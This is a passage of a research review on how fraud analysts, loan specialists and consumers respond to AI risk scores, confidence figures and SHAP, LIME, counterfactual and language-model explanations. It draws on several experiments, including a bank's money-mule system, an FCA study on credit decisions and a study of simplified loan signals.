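| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

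This time the score raised accuracy by nearly six percentage points because analysts blocked fewer legitimate purchases. But they caught hardly any more fraud, and missing fraud costs more than blocking a legitimate purchase. Regret therefore fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a drop too small to count as an improvement.

None of the explanation methods improved on the score alone in regret, accuracy or escalations. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the table. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, so this doesn't prove that LIME is worse, but it does show that accuracy can be a very misleading measure of analysts' performance. Approving every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases were equally large on average, approving them all would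 have led to regret of about 13%, higher than in any condition.

Analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud in the explanation conditions than with the score alone, but the differences were not significant. The 500 purchases, 15% of them fraudulent, contained only about 75 frauds. With so few, a drop from 49% to 39% could easily be chance, and a real drop of that size could easily go undetected. The experiment is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from these explanations, but it can't rule out a modest benefit or modest harm.

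### Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations

Fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved with the score, or about 80%, because the average times include the 600-second penalty for each escalation. Analysts escalated 5.9% of purchases with the data alone, which adds about 35 seconds to the average (0.059 × 600), and 2.2% with the score, which adds about 13 seconds. Their own time per purchase fell only from about 44 to 38 seconds.

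The saving may still be real, since a senior analyst's time costs money. But it depends on there being roughly 11 escalations instead of 30, and on an assumption about how long each one takes. If each took a senior analyst five minutes instead of ten, the saving would shrink from 28 seconds to about 17.

Analysts were slower when they saw an explanation than when they saw the score alone. SHAP added about 16 seconds to the average time and TreeInterpreter about 14, both statistically significant increases. Without the escalation penalty, analysts spent between 42 and 49 seconds on a purchase with a real explanation, 49 with random features and 53 with irrelevant ones. Any list takes time to read, and there was no sign in regret or accuracy that the analysts used the extra time to catch mistakes.

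### Analysts felt surer without deciding better

Analysts said they were sure of their decision in 12% of cases with the data alone and 24% with the score. Explanations added more than ten percentage points. Analysts' ratings of the available information also rose. A bank would probably have bought the explanations if it had judged them only by what its analysts said.

With placebo explanations, which listed random and irrelevant features, the analysts were only about as confident as with the score alone. They rated their information much lower than in any other condition, although they had the same data and score as before, so they could clearly tell the placebo lists from sensible ones. But they did not escalate more purchases when they felt badly informed, and their decisions were about as good as with sensible lists.

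In the interviews, the analysts asked for context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanations to direct them to the relevant data. These requests are reasonable, since "New device" in red doesn't show how many customers with new devices turned out to be honest. Explanations did help microloan evaluators in an experiment, so the problem here may be the task, where the model's predictions are uncertain, or the format of the explanations.

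### Three analysts, one fixed order

All of these results come from three analysts, the only ones available for this merchant. A regression that allowed for differences between them gave almost the same effects on time. But because it corrects only for differences among these three, a bank can't use it to predict how 50 analysts with other habits and training would react.

The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the data alone, then the score, then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. Practice could explain some of the speed they gained with the score and some of their rise in confidence. It is less likely to explain why they slowed down with explanations, since practice should have made them faster. However, SHAP may look slower than the placebos partly because it was the first list the analysts had to get used to. By the end, they may have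 learned to ignore the lists.

The analysts got no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, which they said was an important difference from their normal work. With months of feedback, they might have learned when an explanation deserves attention.

### From lists to written explanations

Language models can turn a feature list into sentences, or investigate an alert and write up the evidence. This could address some of the analysts' complaints, but few researchers have tested whether it does. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 publications on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three reported evidence involving people or users, and one studied people receiving phishing warnings, not fraud analysts. Gabani recommends reporting reviewers' accuracy, workload and over-reliance separately.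 The survey covers little of banks' own fraud work, much of which is never published, so banks may know more than the published research shows.

The publications tend to rate the text the AI produces instead of the analysts' decisions. *FAA Framework* (2025) presents an AI agent that investigates card-fraud alerts in about seven steps, of which 72–83% supported the final decision. Its evaluation rates how relevant, logical and new the evidence was. An analyst could find the evidence relevant and still make the same decision as before, or a worse one.

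*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compares SHAP lists alone with SHAP lists plus a written explanation. In one test, judges predicted whether a change in the input would raise a model's output, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right in 139 of 240 cases with the written explanation (58%) and 64 of 120 without it (53%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence was near the top of the scale in both conditions. Because the judges included the language model GPT-4o, these results are only weak evidence of how people would respond.

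Written explanations can also create work. Banks in the United States have to file a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering, and the final stages of preparing one take between 25 and 315 minutes, according to FinCEN, the agency that receives them. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and Claude 3 draft the narrative part directly from case data. The drafts were decent for simple cases, but for complicated ones the models invented transactions and contacts, and investigators lost the time saved to checking and correcting. Naik and colleagues used this failure to argue for their own system of several specialized AI agents, so they had some interest in finding it. Current models probably invent less, but investigators still have to check each draft for errors.

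Citations can make that checking quicker if they are reliable. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested their reliability on artificial money-laundering alerts, without human analysts. When the language model had only a summary of the alert and some transactions, 62% of its citations pointed to evidence that existed. That rose to 96% when the system retrieved documents and checked the citations, and to 98% with a further set of checks.

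They also removed a key piece of evidence and tested whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its reasoning. It did so 57% of the time with retrieval alone and 76% with the further checks. An explanation can therefore cite a real document that had little influence on the recommendation, the same problem that highlighted sources pose for investment analysts.

### A money-mule system at OCBC

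The most realistic recent evidence comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. The system scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, of which the analysts can investigate about 100. For each alert, SHAP identifies the ten features that most influenced the score, and a language model turns them into a short account of the warning signs.

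Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. They confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules, and alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. This implies that confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 and false alerts fell from about 82 to 33. (Zhang and colleagues also mention 100 reviews a week for four weeks, which doesn't match 302 a month, so these counts are approximate.)

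In feedback sessions, the analysts said that the written explanations made sorting alerts less mentally demanding and let them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. An earlier version had shown SHAP charts, which they found slow to interpret. This feedback is believable and fits what the merchant's analysts said about wanting more context.

The analysts' feedback does not measure workload, and the bank reports no NASA-TLX scores or review times. There was also no control group. The analysts compared the new explanations with their memory of the charts, and gave their opinions to colleagues who had built the system. Their total workload may have risen even if each alert took less effort, because they had 43% more alerts to review and about twice as many real mules to handle.

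The higher share of confirmed alerts can't be attributed to the written explanations either. The new model selects different accounts from the old rules, and Zhang and colleagues give no results for the new model without the explanations. The measure is also partly circular, because an alert counts as confirmed when analysts decide that the customer is a mule, and they decide after reading an explanation of why the customer looks like one. If the explanations made analysts too ready to agree, the confirmation rate would rise. The model also had a precision of 91% on past cases, so most of the improvement is probably real, but some of the labels for those cases came from analysts as well.

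This is a real concern because the language model is told to find suspicious patterns that explain the score, without being asked for innocent explanations. Such one-sided explanations seem to have made people accept more wrong statements in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

The explanations contain mistakes too. On 20 alerts, evaluators gave the chosen model 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. The three models tested sometimes exaggerated a feature's influence tenfold. One published example lists "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" as a reason for suspicion. This may be a misreading of the customer's age, because the scoring model's most influential feature is days since birth. The analyst confirmed that the customer was a mule, so the conclusion was probably right even if the reason was wrong. All 20 alerts involved confirmed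 mules, so the evaluation didn't test how convincing the explanations are when the customer is innocent.

OCBC could find out fairly easily by showing the written account for a random half of the alerts, recording how long each review takes and having the analysts fill in a workload questionnaire for each half. The month's 33 or so false alerts would be too few to measure over-reliance well, so the bank would need to mix in accounts it already knew to be innocent and count how many the analysts confirmed as mules.

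## Lay participants judging loan decisions with AI confidence and explanations

Many AI tools show a confidence figure next to each recommendation, such as "reject, 80% confident". A reviewer could use it to accept the confident recommendations quickly and spend the time saved on the doubtful ones. This only works if the confident recommendations are right more often and reviewers still check them at least a little. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested how people respond to such a figure when judging loan applications.

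### The loan-approval task

Cau and Spano recruited 288 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most had little or no lending experience, and the average self-rating was 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each participant accepted or rejected eight practice loan applications with feedback, then eight more without it. Each application contained 11 details about the applicant and the loan. Participants earned £2.70, plus 12p for each correct decision in the second round.

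The AI was a random forest, the same type of model as in the fraud experiments. It was right about 83% of the time on test data, and participants who received its advice saw that figure. But Cau and Spano chose the applications so that the AI was right on only five of the eight. The correct answer was the outcome recorded in a public dataset of loan requests, not whether the borrower repaid. A participant who turned down a risky applicant could therefore lose the 12p because the dataset recorded an acceptance.

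One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its 83% accuracy. Four more groups saw all of that and one type of explanation:

- Example-based explanations showed three similar past applications and the AI's prediction for each.
- Feature-based explanations used SHAP to show how much each detail counted for or against the prediction.
- Rule-based explanations gave an if–then rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction.
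- Counterfactual explanations showed three altered versions of the application that would have changed the prediction, for example one with a higher income.

After each application, participants rated the task's difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). This single rating is cruder than the NASA-TLX because it can't separate mental demand from frustration. But people can give it after every decision, so it shows which cases felt hard.

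### Confident advice felt easier even when it was wrong

Participants agreed with the AI in about 84% of the high-confidence cases and 61% of the low-confidence ones. In Cau and Spano's statistical model, high confidence multiplied the odds of agreement by about 3.4 (log-odds effect 1.22, standard error 0.12). It also lowered the difficulty rating by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (standard error 0.06), a small but statistically significant drop.

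The published results for each application make it possible to separate right advice from wrong:

| AI advice | Applications | Agreed with the AI | Decided correctly | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% | 88% | 3.1–3.3 |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% | 57% | 3.7–3.8 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% | 21% | 3.3–3.4 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% | 28% | 3.5 |

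Participants found confident advice almost as easy to deal with when it was wrong as when it was right, and easier than correct advice that came with low confidence. Reviewers often look again or ask a colleague because a decision feels difficult. If a display of high confidence removes that feeling, they get no warning in the cases where a second look would help most.

Participants made more correct decisions when the AI's confidence was high, and the effect was statistically significant in a model that also controlled for whether the AI was right. The gain came from participants following good advice more often, not from telling good advice from bad. Across all cases, they were right only about 52% of the time, while always following the AI would have been right 62.5% of the time.

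High-confidence advice was right in two of four cases and low-confidence advice in three of four, so the confidence figure was misleading in this sample. Eight practice cases were hardly enough for participants to discover this, so it would be unfair to call them gullible. The experiment is better evidence of how people react to a confidence figure than of how much harm the figure does in a bank with a decent model.

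The confidence figure also may not have caused the whole effect. Cau and Spano did not show the same application with high confidence to some people and low confidence to others. Models tend to report higher confidence for clear-cut applicants, whom people may find easier to judge anyway. The group without AI judged the same applications, so comparing its difficulty ratings with everyone else's, case by case, would show how much of the drop came from the display.

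The second problem is that the low-confidence figures ran from 9% to 43%, because Cau and Spano derived them from a measure of the model's uncertainty rather than directly from its chance of being right. In a yes-or-no decision, a model that picks the more likely answer should give it at least a 50% chance. Someone who reads "accept, 9% confident" could reasonably conclude that rejecting is the better choice, which may explain some of the disagreement with low-confidence advice.

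Other experiments make it more likely that the display itself has some effect. In a non-financial task in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. In a follow-up on loans and job applications, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found that AI confidence predicted people's accuracy better than any other factor examined. Again, people were more likely to follow correct recommendations when the AI's confidence was high.

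As a remedy, Cau and Spano recommend calibrating the AI's confidence figures so that, for example, it is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. However, the three calibration methods they tried brought no clear improvement in their own model. Calibration would make it more reasonable to follow confident advice, but about one in five recommendations at 80% confidence would still be wrong, and people would probably still find those decisions easy.

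### Counterfactual explanations may help people reject bad advice

Cau and Spano expected feature-based explanations to produce the most accurate decisions. Accuracy rose somewhat with these explanations, but the p-value was 0.035, above the threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The p-value for counterfactuals was lower, at 0.015, but still above the threshold. By that threshold, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy in the planned test, although Cau and Spano write in the abstract that counterfactuals did.

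A further analysis split the cases by whether the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87. When it was right, the effect was 0.84 smaller, leaving 0.03, or practically nothing. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct advice but may sometimes have reduced accuracy when the advice was correct. These can't both be true, because agreeing with correct advice is the same as being right.

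On this reading, counterfactuals helped people reject wrong advice without discouraging them from accepting correct advice. The result is promising, but only about 48 people saw counterfactuals, and each received only three wrong recommendations. Participants also rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature-based explanations, so a lender that chose the type users found clearest might pick the less useful one.

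The study also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Participants rated how well six statements described them, such as preferring complex problems to simple ones. Cau and Spano then split the participants at the median into high and low groups. Among people who saw explanations, the two groups barely differed in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = 0.47). The median split may have hidden a modest effect, since it groups people just above the median with the highest scorers.

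Their later studies had mixed results, so lenders don't yet have a good reason to match explanations to personality. In the follow-up on loans and job applications, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on the trait and increased it among those who scored high, but only when the AI was wrong and unsure. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, let people request explanations and found no significant difference in accuracy or over-reliance between the high and low groups.

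Both groups said the applicant's details influenced them most, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy least. Yet they agreed with the AI 23 percentage points more often when its confidence was high. Unless that difference came entirely from the applications, participants underestimated how much the AI's confidence influenced them.

### An earlier experiment with shares

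The group had already studied confidence and explanations together in a stock-market task. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) asked 184 people with little or no trading experience to make four decisions about buying or selling shares. An AI predicted whether each share's price would rise or fall over the next week, and half of the predictions were wrong by design.

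When the AI was confident, people decided correctly 52.5% of the time with feature-based explanations and 50.5% with rule-based ones, but 43.0% with examples of similar past situations. When it was not confident, they did best without explanations (52.4%). Cau and colleagues therefore suggest showing explanations only when the AI is confident.

The evidence for that advice is weak. The best results were barely better than chance, so the successful explanations mostly brought people back up to chance. The advice also comes from a task of predicting weekly share prices, which is very hard, and it may not apply to loans. In the loan study, the effects of explanations did not depend significantly on the AI's confidence.

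### Consumers challenging credit decisions

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published a much larger experiment, *Credit where credit is due*, in February 2025. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit-card decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Participants imagined being the applicant and read a profile they had to treat as true. They then read a message from the lender with the decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

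Two decisions were correct. The other three were rejections that participants should have challenged:

- In the first, the lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant's profile did not.
- In the second, the algorithm rejected someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their credit limit, solely because of one debt collection account.
- In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000 and rejected the applicant over a late payment and heavy use of credit.

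Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. The data list gave all six items available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but didn't show which ones mattered. The feature list gave only the items the algorithm used and how each affected the decision. A combined version added sources and averages to the feature list. The fourth also included the exact decision rule, such as rejecting anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts.

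These are the shares of participants who challenged each wrong decision, with their overall accuracy and confidence, from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025):

| | Data list | Feature list | Combined | Combined and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | 92.5% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| Too much weight on one item | 76.8% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| Income ignored | 51.3% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 31.5% |
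| Correct across all five decisions | 82.1% | 79.8% | 78.8% | 74.7% |
| Confident about disagreeing | 72.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 76.5% |

Participants spotted wrong inputs slightly less often with the data list than with the feature list, by about three percentage points, or two after adjusting for age and sex. The gap was wider when they had to say what was wrong. Among those who challenged the decision, 69% with the data list correctly gave wrong data as the reason, compared with 80% with the feature list. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives about 64% who both caught and identified the error with the data list, and 76% with the feature list. This difference could matter in practice, because the lender said it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason.

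The data list did better than the feature list when the algorithm's logic was flawed, by 5 points when the algorithm gave too much weight to one item and by 11 points when it ignored income. Explanations made almost no difference when the decision was correct, and more than 90% of participants in every group accepted those decisions.

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A simple error may be easier to see when there is less to read, and information about the algorithm's logic may lead people to check whether it followed that logic rather than whether the logic was sensible. The layout supports the first reason, because in the wrong-data case the feature list had a single row, which contained the error, while the data list had six.

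The layout may also partly explain the result for flawed logic. When the algorithm ignored income, the data list still showed the applicant's income of £280,000 next to the average of £43,166 for past applicants. The other explanations left income out, so participants had to remember it from the profile or go back to check.

But the layout can't explain the effect of adding the decision rule, since the two combined versions differed only in that rule. Adding the rule lowered the share of participants who challenged the decision by 12 percentage points when the algorithm gave too much weight to one item, 5 when it ignored income and 2 when the data were wrong. This fits the idea that people started checking whether the algorithm had followed its rule. A rule that rejects anyone with a debt collection account is easy to apply, and participants who applied it would reach the same decision as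 the lender.

The detection rates for flawed logic should be treated with some caution because participants had no way to verify those errors. Belton and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. The applicant with the £280,000 income was using 80% of their credit limit and had paid off only 2% of their credit. A careful person could accept that rejection, so some participants may have disagreed with the researchers rather than missed an error. This affects the overall rates more than the differences between groups, because participants were randomly assigned to an explanation type. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four types is better than none.

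People who saw the data list were best at judging the decisions but the least satisfied. Only 62% said they had enough information, compared with 74–79% in the other groups, and they were also less confident about disagreeing. However, participants were asked how confident they would feel disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, which measures willingness to object more than skill at noticing errors. An explanation could therefore make people more willing to challenge a lender but less able to notice errors.

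### How far the results apply to professionals

The FCA's participants were ordinary adults, like the people who receive these messages. Real applicants may be better at spotting wrong data, since they usually know whether they have had a debt collection account. They may also be upset enough about a rejection to challenge it whatever the explanation, which participants playing a role for a small payment are less likely to do.

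Loan officers differ from both groups of participants in ways that probably change the size of the effects. They know how lenders normally weigh income against late payments, so they should catch more of the flawed logic than consumers did. They can ask for another document or speak to the applicant. They are also accountable for bad loans, which gives them a stronger reason to check than a 12p bonus.

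Experience may also make loan officers surer of their own judgment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, in an experiment outside finance, people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own first answer and 36% of the time when they were most sure. If loan officers behave similarly, a confidence figure should sway them less than it swayed Cau and Spano's participants. This would protect them from some bad advice but also make them reject some good advice.

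On the other hand, professionals usually work with a model that is right far more often than five times out of eight. After months of good recommendations, a loan officer has sound reasons to accept the confident ones and less reason to keep checking them, and a long queue makes it more tempting to stop. Professional fraud reviewers also worked faster and felt surer with a risk score, without a clear reduction in losses, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent people from becoming more confident when their decisions haven't improved.

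The feeling of ease is therefore the result most likely to carry over to professionals, while the exact rates of over-reliance and error detection are the least likely. But it may depend on the display, because some professionals see the borrower's probability of default instead of the AI's confidence in its advice. A bank could test this by randomly varying the AI confidence shown to its loan officers for the same applications.

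## Loan specialists given a simplified risk score

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) report an experiment in which loan specialists made more accurate decisions when they learned only whether an applicant's estimated chance of repaying was above 50% than when they saw the exact percentage. The exact percentage contains more information, but they argue that it can lead to worse decisions when people give it the wrong weight.

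Mortgage lenders in the United States already work with coarsened advice, in which a few broad categories replace a detailed signal. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, run automated systems that sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible".

### Fifty loan decisions with five kinds of help

In October and early November 2024, 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States completed the experiment. They had 12 years of experience on average. Each judged ten practice applications without AI and then 50 more, ten in each of five conditions, which came in random order:

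- no AI
- the full probability, meaning the AI's estimate from 0 to 100 of the chance that the applicant would repay on time
- a yes-or-no signal for whether that estimate was above 30%
- the same signal with a cut-off of 50%
- the same signal with a cut-off of 70%

A high score is good news here, unlike a high fraud score.

The applications came from Home Credit, an international lender. Specialists saw the loan amount, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. They earned $0.10 for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who repaid on time, according to Home Credit's records, or denying someone who did not. In Cau and Spano's loan task, by contrast, a correct decision only had to match an earlier acceptance or rejection.

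The AI was trained on about 300,000 Home Credit applications, and it used every detail on the specialists' screens. The instructions made this clear. Specialists therefore had no useful information that the AI lacked, and their best strategy was to ignore their own impressions and approve anyone with a score above 50%. This would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for approving everyone.

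### How pooling scores can change a decision

Dreyfuss and Hoong compare specialists with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who gives each piece of evidence the weight it deserves. Specialists disagree with this reasoner over some range of scores. Coarsening the score puts that range in the same category as scores on which they agree.

Suppose an officer reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 40%. The officer's final estimate gives that first impression a weight of 60% and the AI's score a weight of 40%. This gives the AI's score too little weight, because the score already reflects everything the officer read. If the score is 60%, the officer's final estimate is 48% (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60), and the officer denies the loan even though the applicant will probably repay. After a first impression of 40%, the officer approves only if the score is above 65%.

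Now take five applicants who all make the same first impression on this officer but have different scores:

| AI score | Officer's estimate with the exact score | Decision with the exact score | Decision with "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 46% | Deny | Approve |
| 60% | 48% | Deny | Approve |
| 75% | 54% | Approve | Approve |
| 90% | 60% | Approve | Approve |
| 95% | 62% | Approve | Approve |

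An officer who knows that the five scores average 75%, but sees only "above 50%" for each applicant, estimates 54% for all of them (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 75) and approves them all. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the expected number of correct decisions rises from 3.45 to 3.75 out of five. The officer still underweights the AI as much as before, but no longer sees the scores of 55% and 60%, which looked weak enough to dismiss.

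Pooling can also lead to worse decisions. A second officer who used the same weights but started from a first impression of 25% would approve only the applicants at 90% and 95% if shown exact scores. If told just "above 50%", this officer would estimate 45% for all five applicants and turn them all down, reducing the expected number of correct decisions from 2.95 to 1.25. Whether coarsening helps overall depends on how many officers resemble the first one.

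If a bank knew an officer's first impression of each case, it could choose a cut-off to match that impression. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some yes-or-no signal would then always work better than the full score for an officer who gives the score the wrong weight. Banks rarely know officers' first impressions, so they need one cut-off that works reasonably well for everyone.

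### Why the best single cut-off is near 50%

With equal rewards for correct approvals and correct denials, someone who saw only the AI's score should approve whenever it is above 50%. If the bank raised the cut-off to 60%, officers who followed the signal would deny applicants with scores of 50–60%, most of whom would repay. With a cut-off of 40%, they would approve applicants with scores of 40–50%, most of whom would not repay. These mistakes reduce the expected reward only slightly when the cut-off is near 50%, and by more as it moves further away.

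Moving the cut-off also changes which officers follow the signal. "Above 70%" is stronger evidence than "above 50%", so it may persuade an officer with serious doubts, but "below 70%" is a weaker reason to deny a loan than "below 50%". This could shift the best cut-off, though Dreyfuss and Hoong expect the shift to be small because few officers would react differently to cut-offs of 50% and 52%.

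The 50% cut-off comes from the experiment's bonus and is not a general rule for lending. If a default cost a bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, the best cut-off would be near an 80% chance of repayment, where approval breaks even (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). A bank that copied the experiment's cut-off without checking its own costs could approve many unprofitable loans.

### The 50% signal beat the full probability

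| Signal | Correct decisions | Difference from the 50% signal | Difference after adjusting for the applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% | −6.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Full probability | 69.8% | −4.0 points | −2.9 points |
| Yes or no at 30% | 68.8% | −5.0 points | −4.0 points |
| Yes or no at 50% | 73.8% | – | – |
| Yes or no at 70% | 66.6% | −7.2 points | −5.8 points |

All the differences from the 50% signal are statistically significant. The adjustment is needed because specialists happened to judge a slightly different mix of applications in each condition. Specialists did two points better with the full probability than with no AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

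On their own, the specialists did barely better than someone who approved every application. This is a poor test of their expertise, because they had only a few numbers to go on and none of the documents or conversations they would normally have. But their performance left a lot of room for improvement.

Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 50% signal closed 40% of the gap between the full-probability condition and the ideal reasoner. That figure fits an appendix table that seems to cover only the cases, about 80% of the total, in which specialists gave their own estimate before seeing the signal. Across all decisions, the signal closed 4 points of a 12-point gap, or about a third. Even with the best signal, specialists were still 8 points less accurate than the AI alone.

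The signals at 30% and 70% were no better than having no AI, so simplicity by itself didn't help. But these two conditions can't show that pooling caused the improvement at 50%. The message, "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above [threshold]", looks much like a recommendation, and "yes" matched the best decision only at 50%. Specialists may have improved partly because the message gave them a clear instruction. Showing the average repayment rate of everyone above 50%, without the word "yes", would help separate the two explanations.

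The 50% signal's advantage over the full probability is also less certain than its advantage over no AI. About a third of the specialists came from Prolific or the freelancing website Upwork. Among the other 96, the signal still beat no AI by about six points. It beat the full probability by 4.0 points before adjusting for the applications and 1.8 after, but neither lead was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

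The published statistics also suggest that all participants judged the same 50 or so applications. If so, the AI's 82% means about 41 correct answers and the 66% for approving every application means about 33, so the gap between them could be noticeably different with another 50 applications.

### Most of the improvement came from doubtful cases

Because specialists usually gave their own estimate first, Dreyfuss and Hoong could work out how specialists combined it with the score. The specialists gave their own estimate too much weight, most clearly with the worst applicants. None of the applicants with scores of 33% or lower repaid on time, yet specialists who saw the exact score still approved 13% of them. With the 50% signal, they approved 9%.

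As the theory predicts, the 50% signal improved most on the full probability for applicants with scores between 34% and 66%. Specialists were right about 66% of these applicants with the 50% signal, 58% with the full probability and 61% without AI, so the full probability may have made them slightly less accurate. For higher and lower scores, the 50% signal was only about three points better than the full probability. Most of the improvement came from denying fewer people who would have repaid.

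Specialists tended to follow the 50% signal when their own estimate was between 40% and 90%, and to override it otherwise. When their estimate was 33% or lower, they were right about 58% of the time whether they had the 50% signal, the full probability or no AI. The signal didn't noticeably help or harm the decisions of specialists who already had a low opinion of the applicant, whereas in the example it harmed the second officer's decision.

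To test for algorithm aversion, the study also asked specialists to estimate the chance that a bicycle was faulty after a human inspector had classified it as defective, and again after an equally accurate AI had done so. The 36 specialists who gave the AI the most weight relative to the inspector were 2.7 points more accurate with the full loan probability than with the 50% signal, though this difference could be due to chance. The other 113 were 4.4 points more accurate with the 50% signal. This is consistent with simplifying the score mainly helping people who give the AI too little weight, but the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain because one had only 36 people.

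### Men, newer specialists and the less self-assured gained more

These are the gains in accuracy from the 50% signal, adjusted for the applications:

| Group | Gain over no AI | Gain over the full probability |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.5 points | 4.8 points |
| Women | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Less experienced | 7.2 points | 4.0 points |
| More experienced | 3.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Believed they had less private information | 7.4 points | 3.8 points |
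| Believed they had more private information | 4.2 points | 2.0 points |

Private information here means useful knowledge that the AI lacks. To measure whether specialists believed they had it, the researchers asked them how many of 100 applications they would get right with both the application and the AI score, and how many with the AI score alone. Nobody in this experiment had any, so specialists who thought they did had less reason to override the AI than they believed.

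Only the gap between men and women in the first column is statistically significant. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute it to men's greater willingness to rely on AI, because they report that both sexes were right 64–65% of the time without it. But the plain averages in their appendix are 65% for men and 70% for women without AI, and about 75% for both with the 50% signal. Men may have gained more partly because they started with lower accuracy.

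The same problem affects the comparison by experience. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that, without AI, less experienced specialists were eight points less accurate than more experienced ones, but the plain averages differ by only one point. The larger gap seems to come from regression intercepts, which describe a single reference application rather than the average one. It is plausible that newer staff accept advice more readily, but this experiment provides only weak evidence that they do.

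Differences between loan specialists could justify giving them different cut-offs. A statistical model of each specialist's past decisions assigned 30% of the specialists to the 70% cut-off and 15% to the 30% cut-off, and left the rest at 50%. It predicted a further gain of 2.5 points, but this forecast is based on only ten decisions per specialist in each condition. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a follow-up experiment with 200–300 loan specialists, half of whom would get personalised cut-offs.

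### Preferences and decision time

At the end, specialists could choose what help, if any, they got for two more decisions. The most popular option was the full probability, which 69 people chose. Another 45 chose a yes-or-no signal with a cut-off they could set themselves, and 35 chose no AI, so 54% preferred something simpler than the full probability. Of those who chose no AI, 40% had never used AI, compared with 17% of those who chose the full probability.

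The choices do not look very firm. People who picked the yes-or-no signal would give up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus for it. Those who picked the full probability would pay 2.5 cents for it, but 3.1 cents for the yes-or-no signal they had turned down.

People can also prefer things that don't improve their decisions. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that people acting as lenders in an experiment undervalued explanations even when these made their decisions more accurate. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists often set their own cut-offs above 50%, which would have cost them money under the bonus. Their choices may reflect habits from real lending, where caution makes more sense.

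Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% signal, about three seconds (7%) less than with the full probability. That would save about five minutes over 100 applications. Dreyfuss and Hoong infer that the simple signal reduced cognitive load, which is plausible because there is less to interpret. But they did not ask specialists about workload, and time is only an indirect measure of effort, since specialists may have read the applications less carefully.

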